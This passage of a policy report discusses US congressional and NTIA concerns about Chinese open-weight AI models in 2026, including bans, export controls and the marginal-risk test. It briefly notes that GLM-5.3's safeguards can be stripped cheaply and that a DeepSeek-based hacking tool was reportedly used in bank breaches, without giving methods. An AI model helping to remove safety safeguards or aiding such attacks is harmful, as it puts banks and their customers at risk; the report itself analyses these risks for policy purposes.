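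The chairs compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs thought a model could be harder to remove, because people can download it once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

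Most of these concerns are different from marginal risk. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, divides the possible threats from Chinese AI into four kinds: tampering with software that others depend on, collecting intelligence, helping malicious actors, and displacing American companies. The NTIA's test mainly addresses help for malicious actors. The chairs were mostly worried about the other three, which could harm the company using the model or the economy around it.

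If a delivery company replaces a Chinese model with an equally capable American open-weight one, the chairs' main worry goes away, but hackers have as much help as before because they can still download the Chinese model. If the American model is no better than the Chinese one at any dangerous task, publishing it adds no marginal risk under the future-release condition.

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one question in the investigation was whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open alternative, which explains how they could call open-weight models a security risk and still want more of them. Their 12 recommendations, summarised for The Record in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*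 (2026), include an American open-weight initiative, a standard list of the AI components in a product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Tracking who uses these models is a problem for both the chairs and the NTIA's plan, because the agency listed the number of users among the factors officials should consider. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that people can run an open model on any suitable computer, so nobody has complete usage figures and researchers have to rely on substitutes such as download counts.

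The chairs raised one concern that falls within the NTIA's test. They warned that China's developers were making powerful hacking abilities freely available, and that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. The NTIA mostly lacked this kind of real-world evidence in 2024. An investigator would still have to find out whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools before counting the breaches as evidence of marginal risk.

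The chairs went too far on timing when they wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main evidence was that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, and Barry, using a broader set of hacking tests, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The better argument is that a six-month gap was not safe once the leading models had become this good at hacking.

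### Limits on use, not on publication

The other federal measures of autumn 2026 also targeted the use of Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies' computer systems, as Moolenaar's committee announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Neither these measures nor the House chairs' ban on federal and infrastructure use would stop an American company from publishing weights.

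The industry nevertheless took the possibility of restrictions seriously. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They argued that restrictions would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese systems. The NTIA had made a similar point in 2024.

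Lawyers were still working on questions that the NTIA had left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but wanted any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work after publication, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Existing controls did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, even though the company was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed companies. The rescinded 2025 rule would not have prevented this either, because it exempted published weights.
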